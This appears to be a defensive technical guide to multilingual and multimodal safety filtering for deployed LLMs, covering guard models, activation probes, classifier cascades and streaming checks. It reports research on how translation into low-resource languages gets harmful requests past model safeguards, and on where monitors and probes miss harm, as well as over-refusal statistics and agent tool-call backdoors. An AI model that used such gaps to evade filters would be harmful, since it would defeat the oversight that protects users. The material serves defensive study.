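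Operators may also be able to adapt the guard to long text. kNNGuard compares a model's internal states with those from stored examples of safe and unsafe text. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) found that adding a second set of examples, all long texts, substantially improved its verdicts on long inputs without slowing it down or making it worse on short prompts. This only works for operators with access to a model's internal states, which most hosted models don't provide.

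Splitting a document can also separate the content from the user's instruction. If a user uploads a long medical leaflet and asks for the largest amount a person could take, most windows will contain ordinary information about the medicine. The application should check each window both with and without the instruction, because a neutral instruction can make a guard less likely to flag the text. Checking windows separately will still miss a request whose parts are far apart in the document, so the operator can also check the whole text, preferably with a guard that has done well on long inputs.

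## How far the model's own refusals hold across languages

If the input filter misses a harmful request, the model's safety training may still lead it to refuse. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that this training rarely happens outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages.

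*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of later research, still describes weaker safety in these languages as a consistent finding. But in some recent tests, models differed widely, and several were least safe in English.

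### Sixteen models in ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 requests from MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests, ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 scored the 1.9 million answers, and an answer counted as unsafe if it gave any useful help with the harm.

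Unsafe rates averaged over the ten languages ranged from 2.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 28.1% for a version of Grok 4.1 Fast that doesn't reason before answering. Adjusting the randomness settings changed a model's rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so an operator gains much more from choosing a safer model.

GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. But 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counting each model once is more informative, because configurations of the same model behave alike. By that count, six of the 16 models were least safe in English.

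The pattern was strongest in Grok. Without reasoning, its models gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests and 18.8% of the Bengali ones. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%, so an operator using Grok could reduce unsafe answers in both languages by choosing a reasoning version.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the question. To test this, another model checked Grok's answers and flagged about 2% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as showing a failure to understand. Leaving these out raised the unsafe rate in Javanese, the most affected language, from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. The check also flagged 288 English answers, so some of its flags were probably mistakes.

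The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, whose non-English requests are machine translations. This time, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than before. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on the requests, and nobody has yet explained why some models are. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to each company's strongest model.

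### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model could have a high unsafe rate in Swahili because it is weak in general, because Swahili is difficult for every model, or because a few requests work differently in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct:

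P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0 and 88% when x is 2. The terms θ and δ describe the model, while β, γ and τ describe how hard the request is to handle safely. The table applies the formula to one request, using invented values.

| Term | Meaning | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general tendency to answer safely | 1.5 | 1.5 |
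| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language | 0 | −0.25 |
| β | The request's difficulty in English | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| γ | The language's added difficulty for all models and requests | 0 | 0.1 |
| τ | The added difficulty of this request in this language | 0 | 0.45 |
| α | How sharply this request separates safer models from less safe ones | 2 | 2 |

In English, the formula gives σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(2), or an 88% chance of a safe answer. In Swahili, it gives σ(2 × (1.25 − 1.05)) = σ(0.4), or 60%. If τ were 0, the Swahili figure would be 79%, so about two-thirds of the drop comes from an effect specific to this request in Swahili. The values for δ and τ are realistic, since in the researchers' data δ averaged −0.26 outside English and the median absolute value of τ was 0.46.

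The formula can't separate all of these terms without further assumptions. For example, raising γ for Swahili by 0.1 and lowering τ by 0.1 for every Swahili request would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore picked the 40 requests whose results varied least between languages and assumed τ was close to 0 for them. They also assumed most of the other τ values were small.

The terms δ and γ have a similar problem, since making every model 0.1 weaker in Swahili has the same effect as making Swahili 0.1 harder. Attributing the effect to the models or to the language therefore depends partly on assumption.

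English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are 0 by definition. When the researchers used another language as the reference, an average of about 55 of the 100 largest τ values stayed in the top 100. A developer could use the top 100 to choose requests to inspect, but not every entry is a proven weakness.

### What the formula attributes to each cause

Language alone predicted whether an answer would be safe barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. The full formula reached 0.94 on held-out answers, and 0.89 without τ.

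Specific combinations of request and language mattered more, especially in low-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the requests outside the reference set of 40 were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The figure was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often in requests about physical crimes, such as theft, than in requests about discrimination. But language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so an operator can't reliably predict the gaps from a list of topics.

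When the researchers left out one language, the formula still predicted its results with an AUC of 0.875. An operator adding a language could therefore first test the requests that caused the most trouble in other languages. This would miss requests that fail only in the new language, because τ is unknown until someone tests them there.

Overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. A few errors had large effects, however. The Bengali translations turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it, and changed "drugs" to "medicine" in a question about selling drugs to children. The judge counted 57% of the Bengali answers to the car request as unsafe, although some may only have explained how to warm up an engine.

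Models can also respond differently to accurate translations. Native speakers examined 30 accurately translated requests with some of the largest gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to US Social Security numbers. The sample is too small to show how common such mismatches are.

The original English prompts have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing such a request counts as safe, so an overcautious model can look better than it is. Removing these prompts, or moving them to a separate test of false refusals, would fix this.

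### Counting only requests that were safe in English

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For the harmful requests that each model had answered safely in English, it measured how often the model answered the translations unsafely. Each model's average rate of unsafe answers was between 21.9% and 44.4%.

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), which builds multilingual evaluation systems for AI developers. The company gains if developers believe that English tests aren't enough. But the paper also reports results that weaken a simple sales pitch, including an unstable ranking of the models.

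Counting only requests that the model answered safely in English is meant to separate the effect of translation from unsafe behaviour that already exists in English. But this method can record only losses of safety, because it leaves out requests that the model answered unsafely in English and safely in translation. Suppose a model answers 20% of requests unsafely at random, whatever the language. On average, it answers 80 of 100 requests safely in English and 16 of those 80 unsafely in translation. Its score is 20%, even though translation had no effect.

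The table compares this model with one that translation actually makes less safe. It counts both answers to each request, and the numbers are again invented.

| Result for 100 requests | Random model | Model weakened by translation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both languages | 64 | 64 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in translation | 16 | 16 |
| Unsafe in English, safe in translation | 16 | 0 |
| Unsafe in both languages | 4 | 20 |
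| Share unsafe in English | 20% | 20% |
| Share unsafe in translation | 20% | 36% |
| Score counting only requests safe in English | 20% | 20% |

Both models score 20%, but only the second gives more unsafe answers in translation. To tell them apart, a tester can compare the overall unsafe rates or count changes both from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe. A tester can also send each English request twice. Of the requests answered safely the first time, the share answered unsafely the second time shows how much of the score is due to chance. For the random model, that share would also be 20%.

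A model's answers to the same request are likely to vary randomly. Zhang and colleagues found that models answered repeated requests less consistently in low-resource languages than in English. A model that usually refuses a translated request can therefore still sometimes give an unsafe answer.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated different parts of the same prompts and compared how often models refused them. For a Mistral model, the Spanish comparison changed the result for 28 prompts in one direction and 2 in the other, which is a clear effect. In Chinese, the split was 18 to 13, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost half the time. It helps to count changes in both directions, because counting only the 18 would have made the effect in Chinese seem much larger.

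### How much of Migone's result is chance

Migone found that the unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families, and models differed in which families were weakest. These differences between models remained under every control he applied. Purely random unsafe answers wouldn't cluster by language family, so language or translation probably has a real effect. But we can't tell from the clustering how much of the 21.9% to 44.4% would remain after subtracting random changes.

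Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same study, with ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 answers, but reports how much overall unsafe rates rose from English to the low-resource languages. The rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the most affected models, about 15 for a middle group and 6 to 9 for a third group. They rose by less than 6 points for the last group, which was unsafe in every language.

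These increases are much smaller than Migone's conditional rates, partly because the two measures have different denominators. Random changes between safe and unsafe answers are probably another reason. Suppose a model in the last group answers 40 of 100 requests unsafely in English. Even at Migone's lowest rate, it would answer about 13 of the other 60 unsafely in translation. For the overall rate to rise by less than 6 points, more than 7 of the original 40 answers would have to change from unsafe to safe, and Migone's measure doesn't count those changes.

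Poor translations also complicate these results. Welo Data used commercial machine translation and checked samples of the output. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that machine-translated requests produced unsafe answers 11.15% of the time, compared with 10.19% for human translations. The difference is small, but translation is likely to be worse in many of Migone's 78 languages. He reports that garbled translations may partly explain the broadly shared ranking of language families.

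These rates are also a poor way for an operator to choose a model. Migone compared three ways of selecting the English-safe requests, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although the answers were the same. Overall unsafe rates for the operator's own languages would be easier to interpret.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two headline results can both be true. Across all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. If all the unsafe Bengali answers were to requests Grok answered safely in English, Migone's method would give it a rate of 12.3 out of 78, or about 16%. If the unsafe answers in the two languages were unrelated, the rate would be 12.3%. Either rate would look like a weakness in Bengali, even though Grok gave fewer unsafe answers in Bengali than in English.

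Welo Data describes safety as strongest in English, while Zhang and colleagues found English to be the least safe language when they combined all their configurations. Grok strongly influenced that average because it supplied 16 of their 61 configurations and had by far the highest unsafe rates. The two studies also used different sets of requests, and Welo Data's languages were nearly all low-resource, while Zhang and colleagues included Chinese, Italian and Korean.

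How requests are phrased could explain other conflicting results. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models are safer in high-resource languages when requests are plain, but more vulnerable in those languages when requests are adversarial, meaning worded to keep a model from refusing. Phrasing doesn't readily explain Grok's results, because the MultiJail requests are mostly plain questions.

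Losses in other languages are easier to interpret when a model gives no unsafe answers in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered all 75 harmful requests safely in English but gave 35 unsafe answers (9.3% of 375) to the same requests in five other languages. The rate was 6.7% in Tagalog and 10.7% each in Swahili and Bengali. Since every English answer was safe, Migone's method would give the same 9.3%. Machine translation and mistakes by the small guard model that judged the answers may account for some of the unsafe results, but an operator using this model for Tagalog should add a filter that works in that language.

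Language family may offer a rough guide to which languages to test first. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in those Indo-European languages were unsafe, the rate in the other two families would be 29% to 32%. Niger-Congo includes Swahili, Yoruba and Igbo. The gap was smaller for the Austronesian family, which includes Tagalog and Javanese. But Javanese had the largest share of unusually difficult requests in the Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues, so a language still needs testing even if its family has a good average.

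### Refusing too little or too much

A model can also become less useful in another language by refusing harmless requests. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open models on the *XSTest* prompts translated into 11 languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B refused unsafe prompts at a similar rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

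In some languages, Qwen refuses two to four times as many harmless questions that sound dangerous as it does in others. Users would notice the difference, but if an operator tested only harmful requests, Qwen would appear to work equally well in every language.

The table uses figures from *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) to show how much false refusals vary. It gives the percentage of harmless requests that three open models refused when those requests closely resembled harmful ones.

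| Language | Qwen 27B | Llama 70B | Olmo 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Arabic | 0 | 1.2 | 17.2 |
| Bengali | 0 | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Amharic | 0 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| Albanian | 0 | 0.6 | 24.4 |

Llama refused far more harmless requests in Amharic than in Albanian, while Olmo did the opposite, so the amount of text available in a language clearly isn't the only cause of the differences. Qwen's refusal rates of zero on harmless requests don't show whether it also answered the harmful ones.

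### When the model or the judge doesn't understand

Some models avoid unsafe answers because they can't understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Most of the models refused less often in these languages than in English. In Yoruba, however, poor comprehension limited how far the models engaged with requests, and the study concludes that what looked like safety in such cases was largely a failure to engage.

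If a model gives few unsafe answers in Yoruba because it understands the language poorly, that safety could disappear when the developer releases a version that understands it better. An operator should therefore repeat its tests after each model update. It should also ask some harmless questions in the same language. If the model can't answer those either, its lack of unsafe answers is weak evidence about its safety training. Grok's low rate of misunderstanding in Javanese shows that this problem doesn't affect every model or every low-resource language.

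The automated judge that scores the answers can fail in the same way. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on original answers with its verdicts on translations of the same answers. The verdicts matched for 94.7% of answers to requests in Haitian Creole but only 72.4% of answers to requests in Igbo. For the Igbo requests, the judge labelled 46.6% of the original answers harmful and 57.1% of the translations. Judging only the originals could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

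Translation can introduce errors, so a higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. A practical check is to judge each answer in both the original and the translation, and have a native speaker review those that get different verdicts. In the Igbo sample, that would have meant reviewing 45 of 163 answers.

The measured unsafe rate can depend on which model judges the answers, even when judges mostly agree. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge on a sample of answers, the unsafe rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. The three automated judges they compared agreed most in Korean and least in Javanese. An operator comparing two models, or one model in two languages, should use the same judge throughout and check its verdicts by hand in each language.

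### Checking the model for a new language

A model's system card, where the developer describes its testing, is a good place to look for refusal rates by language. The operator should check whether those rates were measured on the model alone or with the developer's filters, and whether the card also includes false refusals.

For the health assistant, the operator could send the same harmful and harmless requests to each candidate model in English and Tagalog, several times each. The operator should also put its overdose rule in the system prompt and test whether each model follows it in both languages. If a model follows the rule only in English, the operator can choose another model, or keep this one and send Tagalog messages through a stricter multilingual guard model first.

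## Checking the answer and the whole exchange

If the input filter can't process a request and the model doesn't refuse it, a check on the answer may still catch the request. The answer is usually text in standard spelling, whatever form the request took. Suppose the health assistant's input filter never receives the photograph of the Tagalog label. The user typed the question in English, so the model will probably reply in English, perhaps with "These are 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and an adult can take two at a time." A filter that works on English text can apply the overdose rule to that sentence without the label.

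This works only if the answer reveals enough. If the model just writes "Two", neither the answer nor the typed question names a medicine. The operator can reduce this problem by instructing the model to name the medicine and its strength whenever it gives a dose.

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much checking the answer helps by running the same guards on requests alone and then on requests with GPT-4o's finished answers. The harmful requests were worded to hide their purpose, which put the guards in a similar position to a filter that can't read a language. The smallest Qwen3Guard model let harmful answers through for 55.7% of these requests when it checked only the request, and for 30.3% when it also checked the answer. Its refusals of harmless but sensitive requests also fell, from 26.2% to 17.1%. A second guard, YuFeng-XGuard, improved much less, letting through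 24.6% without the answer and 22.1% with it. On one of the four sets of disguised requests, Qwen3Guard did slightly worse with the answer than without it.

### When the filter reads the answer's language badly

A user who types in Hindi will usually get an answer in Hindi, so the answer filter must handle the same language as the input filter. The best recent figures come from *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which presents an answer guard from the developers of HaloGuard 1.0. The guard reads the request and the answer, and gives a new probability of harm after each token of the answer. It has an English version and a version for 17 languages, each with 0.8 billion parameters.

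The multilingual version had an F1 of 0.831 on the 29,053 labelled answers in PolyGuardPrompts. The table shows its error rates.

| Language or group | False-alarm rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.871 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.2 | 5.8 | 0.855 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.831 |
| Arabic | 6.2 | 7.4 | 0.827 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.739 |
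| Hindi | 12.8 | 22.2 | 0.642 |

Each language has 1,709 answers, of which about 284 are harmful. In Hindi, the guard therefore missed about 63 harmful answers and flagged about 182 harmless ones, so nearly half of its flags were wrong. In English, it missed about 13 and wrongly flagged about 67.

These scores probably overstate the guard's performance somewhat. After the first round of training, its F1 was only 0.649. The developers then created extra training examples modelled on its failures on this benchmark. They kept the benchmark's answers out of the training data, but training on similar cases still gives the guard an advantage. The strongest competitor on the same labels, a Qwen3Guard model five times the size, scored 0.781.

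Answers also seem to be harder to judge than requests. Three English benchmarks have labels for both. On WildGuardTest, the small HaloGuard 1.0 scored 0.959 on requests, while HaloGuard 2.0 scored 0.719 on answers and missed 30.1% of the harmful ones. The gaps on the other two benchmarks were 0.023 and 0.044.

For Hindi, the operator can check each answer in both the original and an English translation, as it can with users' messages. Answers should be easier to translate than users' messages, because models mostly write in the standard script with few spelling mistakes. Answers that mix Hindi and English are riskier, since every training example for HaloGuard 2.0 was in one language. The operator can tell the model to answer mixed-language messages in a single language.

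If the assistant answers in speech, the application can check the text before converting it. Generated images need the same checks as uploaded ones. HaloGuard 2.0 doesn't check tool calls, so an agent needs a separate check before each call.

### Filters that judge the question instead

An answer filter that also receives the request can learn to ignore the answer. It then offers little protection when it can't interpret the request, even though the operator most needs the filter in those cases.

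Lenin and colleagues found this fault in the first version of their English guard. They built 332 pairs of answers, each pair responding to one request. One answer stayed safe, and the other became harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. If its verdicts had been based on the answers, it would sometimes have made that mistake, so they were probably based on the request. Its first flag on the harmful answers typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

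This is because almost 98% of the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by predicting the label from the request. The developers responded with 106,043 new answers, pairing every safe answer with a harmful one to the same request. For the overdose rule, the safe answer might direct a distressed user to a poison centre, while the harmful one gives a dangerous quantity.

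Two attempts to build such data failed. In the first, relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding harmful counterparts, halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points. In the second, different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. The guard's score on the matched pairs jumped to 88%, but its benchmark F1 barely changed, partly because the guard could distinguish the two models' writing styles. Both answers in a pair should therefore come from the same model.

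The released guard averages the weights of the original and retrained versions, which raised its F1 on six English benchmarks from 0.728 to 0.836. But averaging also undoes some of the correction from retraining. In an earlier round, the average had a better F1 than the retrained version alone but caught 47.6% of the harm that began mid-answer, compared with 72.6% for the retrained version.

The multilingual version may still have some of the original fault. In its main training data, every harmful answer is labeled harmful from the first token, and the matched-pair results come from the English guard. An operator can check by having Hindi speakers write a safe and an unsafe answer to each of a few dozen questions, then counting how often the guard flags only the unsafe one.

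### Anthropic's cascade, step by step

Running a large exchange classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute. Constitutional Classifiers++, built by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, avoids most of that compute by using an activation probe first.

The numbers that a probe reads are called activations, and each layer of the model produces thousands of them for every token. A simple probe turns them into a probability:

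p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the formula for safe answers across languages. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

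In the final system, an exchange goes through these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the conversation and starts its answer. The probe scores the activations from all layers at each token and keeps a running average, so that one odd token is less likely to set it off.
2. If the average stays below a threshold, the answer continues without further checks. This happens for about 94.5% of traffic.
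3. If the average crosses the threshold, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the answer so far together with the conversation.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the total is too high, it stops the answer.

The raw scores are the values before σ converts them into probabilities. Suppose the probe gives 2, which alone would mean an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.25, or 44%, so the classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe. The probe and the classifier complement each other because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. The combination performed better than either one alone on stored attacks.

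The table compares the system with its predecessors, the oldest of which used separate filters for requests and answers. Testers tried to find a single method that would make the guarded model answer eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted a method as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the eight and produced at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

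| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, although newer models and better engineering account for part of it. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10,000 requests a day would refuse about five.

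The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. No method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Because there was only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 28 per million attempts, a range that includes the rates of all the older systems. The researchers had also changed the rewards and half of the questions since testing the first two systems. They also found that ordinary software bugs could disable a good classifier, so the finished application needs testing as well as the classifier.

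The paper covers only requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gives no results by language and none for images, audio or documents. An operator can copy the design but can't assume that the same error rates apply to, for example, overdose questions in Tagalog.

An operator who runs an open model can train its own probe, but on most hosted models only the provider can add one.

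### Whether a probe works in other languages

A probe is attractive for multilingual filtering because it needs no translator for Tagalog text and no OCR for a photograph. It reads the activations the model produces when it processes the input. However, it may have learned to recognise harm only in the kinds of input its developers used for training.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports tests of probes that look for cyberattack requests in users' input. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99.1% of attacks in very long inputs, because the harmless text lowered the average. A probe that scored short windows and kept the highest score missed 3.0%, even though it was trained only on short inputs. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the overall error further, although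 the margins of error were wide.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. A score based on activations from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. However, harmful requests scored lower in the low-resource languages, much as they did with the invented filter that halved its scores outside English. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the language often improved the results.

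However, these harmless requests were easy to recognise. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes only on English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. They first used clearly harmless requests, then the harmless requests in *XSTest* that resemble harmful ones. The table shows the AUC for some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen, clearly harmless requests | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, look-alikes |
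|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

With look-alikes, the Amharic probe performed close to chance, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. Poor translation probably explains part of the Amharic result, but it explains the Telugu result less well. Telugu translations scored about as well as Vietnamese ones on an automatic quality check, yet on Qwen the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. The results cover only three low-resource languages and 450 prompts, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

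The two studies are compatible if the models represent harm in low-resource languages, but only roughly. An operator can measure the AUC on look-alikes in each language before adjusting anything. A new threshold may be enough if the AUC is high, but if it is near 0.5, the operator should translate the messages or use a different guard.

Training in more languages may help. A different system also called *OmniGuard*, by Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), uses a 70-billion-parameter model's activations from the layer where translations of the same sentence are most similar. Its developers trained it on about half of its languages, and it averaged 86.2% accuracy across 53 natural languages. Some of its test sets contain almost only harmful requests, so this average is weak evidence of how often it raises false alarms.

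A probe may also need a new threshold even when the language stays the same. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset didn't suit another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes still ranked requests about equally well on later models developed from the same base model. Unrelated models each need their own probe because each model arranges its activations differently. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), answer-reading probes for four model families had essentially unrelated weights.

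### Whether a text probe works on images

There is less evidence about images, and most of it concerns the models' own refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, examined ten models that accept images. About five directions in the activations (weighted combinations of the activation values) captured what the models used to recognise harmful text, but capturing the same for harmful images took at least 50. A probe trained on text would therefore probably miss much of the information that matters for recognising harmful images.

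The models recognise harmful content more easily when it appears as words in an image than when it appears as a picture. When Li and colleagues paired images with the same neutral request for instructions, the models refused 10% to 93% of requests with harmful pictures and 62% to 100% of those with images of harmful text. A text-trained probe may therefore work better on the photographed tablet label than on a photograph of loose tablets.

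*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) describes a similar gap in one Llama model, whose middle layers separated harmful from harmless text but did not separate requests with harmful images from harmless requests. But some of the signal from text can be carried over to requests with images. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adding a pattern of activations from harmful text made a model more likely to refuse risky combinations of image and text, with less effect on harmless ones.

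Until someone shows that a text probe works on photographs, training on data from the channel itself is safer. Verma and colleagues trained separate classifiers for images and audio, on separate models, and reached 88.3% accuracy on images and 93.1% on audio.

### Checking while the model writes

Chat assistants usually display an answer as the model writes it, so if the filter checks only the finished answer, the user may already have read something harmful. The application can hold back the whole answer until the check finishes, which is safest but makes long answers feel slow. Otherwise, the filter has to check unfinished text.

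Unfinished text is easy to misjudge. An answer about preventing overdoses can look alarming as soon as the word "overdose" appears. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard led to the refusal of 28.4% of harmless but sensitive requests. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), people marked where harm began in 300 answers. Two streaming guards tended to step in before that point, which suggests they were reacting to individual words.

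Wang and colleagues reduced these false alarms by adding a second check. When the first check flags a token, the second predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer and classifies it. The system blocks the answer only if both checks flag it. Together with improved training for the first check, this cut wrong refusals to 7.2% and harmful answers from 17.2% to 12.5%. The improved first check alone would have let through slightly fewer harmful answers, at 12.0%. The model keeps writing while the second check runs, so the application should pause the display at the first flag.

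A simpler method is to require more evidence before stopping an answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops after a set number of harmful tokens. The operator can raise that number to reduce false alarms or lower it to stop sooner. The English HaloGuard 2.0 stops after one token scoring at least 0.975 or two in a row scoring at least 0.70. The multilingual version needs three in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens. "Eight" could be a dangerous answer to a question about tablets, so the application should send very short answers to another filter.

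*SentGuard* (2026) presents a guard that checks answers sentence by sentence. On five benchmarks, stopping early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per harmful answer compared with checking at the end. Whole sentences may also be a better unit to check in languages such as Japanese, where the "not" in "do not take more than two" comes at the end.

With any of these methods, some harmful text can appear before the guard detects it. The application can prevent most of this by holding back the most recent tokens. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 50 delays the text by one second. Most of the health assistant's answers about doses need only a few sentences, so it can hold each of those until the whole answer has been checked and stream only longer explanations.

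## Combining layers, setting thresholds and limiting false alarms

Every filter and model described so far misses some harmful requests, so operators usually combine several layers, an approach known as defence in depth. How much another layer adds depends mostly on whether it fails on the same requests as the others.

### When a second layer helps

Suppose two filters each miss 20 of 100 harmful requests, and the application acts if either of them flags a request. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 20% of the 20 requests that the first missed, so both miss 4. If they miss the same requests, all 20 get through.

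To find where a real pair falls, the operator can run the second filter on the requests the first one missed. If it misses half of them, the pair misses 10%. A layer's results on its own can be misleading here. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's pipeline, for example, the input filter had already stopped most of the prompts the model would have refused.

When either of two filters can block a request, the pair raises fewer false alarms if both flag the same harmless requests. If each filter flags 5% of harmless requests, the pair flags 5% with complete overlap and 10% with none. The best second filter therefore misses different harmful requests from the first but raises its false alarms on the same harmless ones.

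Real filters can be far from this ideal. *SilentCall: Hidden Tool-Call Backdoors in Open-Weight Agents* (2026) tested ways of catching harmful tool calls by AI agents. Two small judge models wrongly flagged similar numbers of harmless calls (435 and 505), but both flagged only 113 of the 827 calls that at least one of them flagged. The larger model tended to flag legitimate work that needs special permissions, such as logging in to a software registry, while the smaller one flagged harmless commands that only read information.

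Acting only when both judges flag a call would cut the false alarms to 113, but it would let through every harmful call that either judge missed. With the two hypothetical filters above, this rule would raise the miss rate from 20% to 36% if their errors were independent. *SilentCall* describes two harmful calls that a classifier correctly flagged but the smaller judge then approved. A second check that can overrule the first should therefore be the more accurate of the two.

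### Choosing layers that read different things

Two filters will both miss harmful content that neither receives. Suppose 80 of 100 harmful requests arrive as typed text and 20 as photographs. Each filter below misses 20% of the requests it can read, and the filters' errors are independent.

| Filters | Typed requests missed | Photographs missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text-only filter | 16 | 20 | 36 |
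| Two text-only filters | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Three text-only filters | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| One text-only filter and one that reads both | 3 | 4 | 7 |

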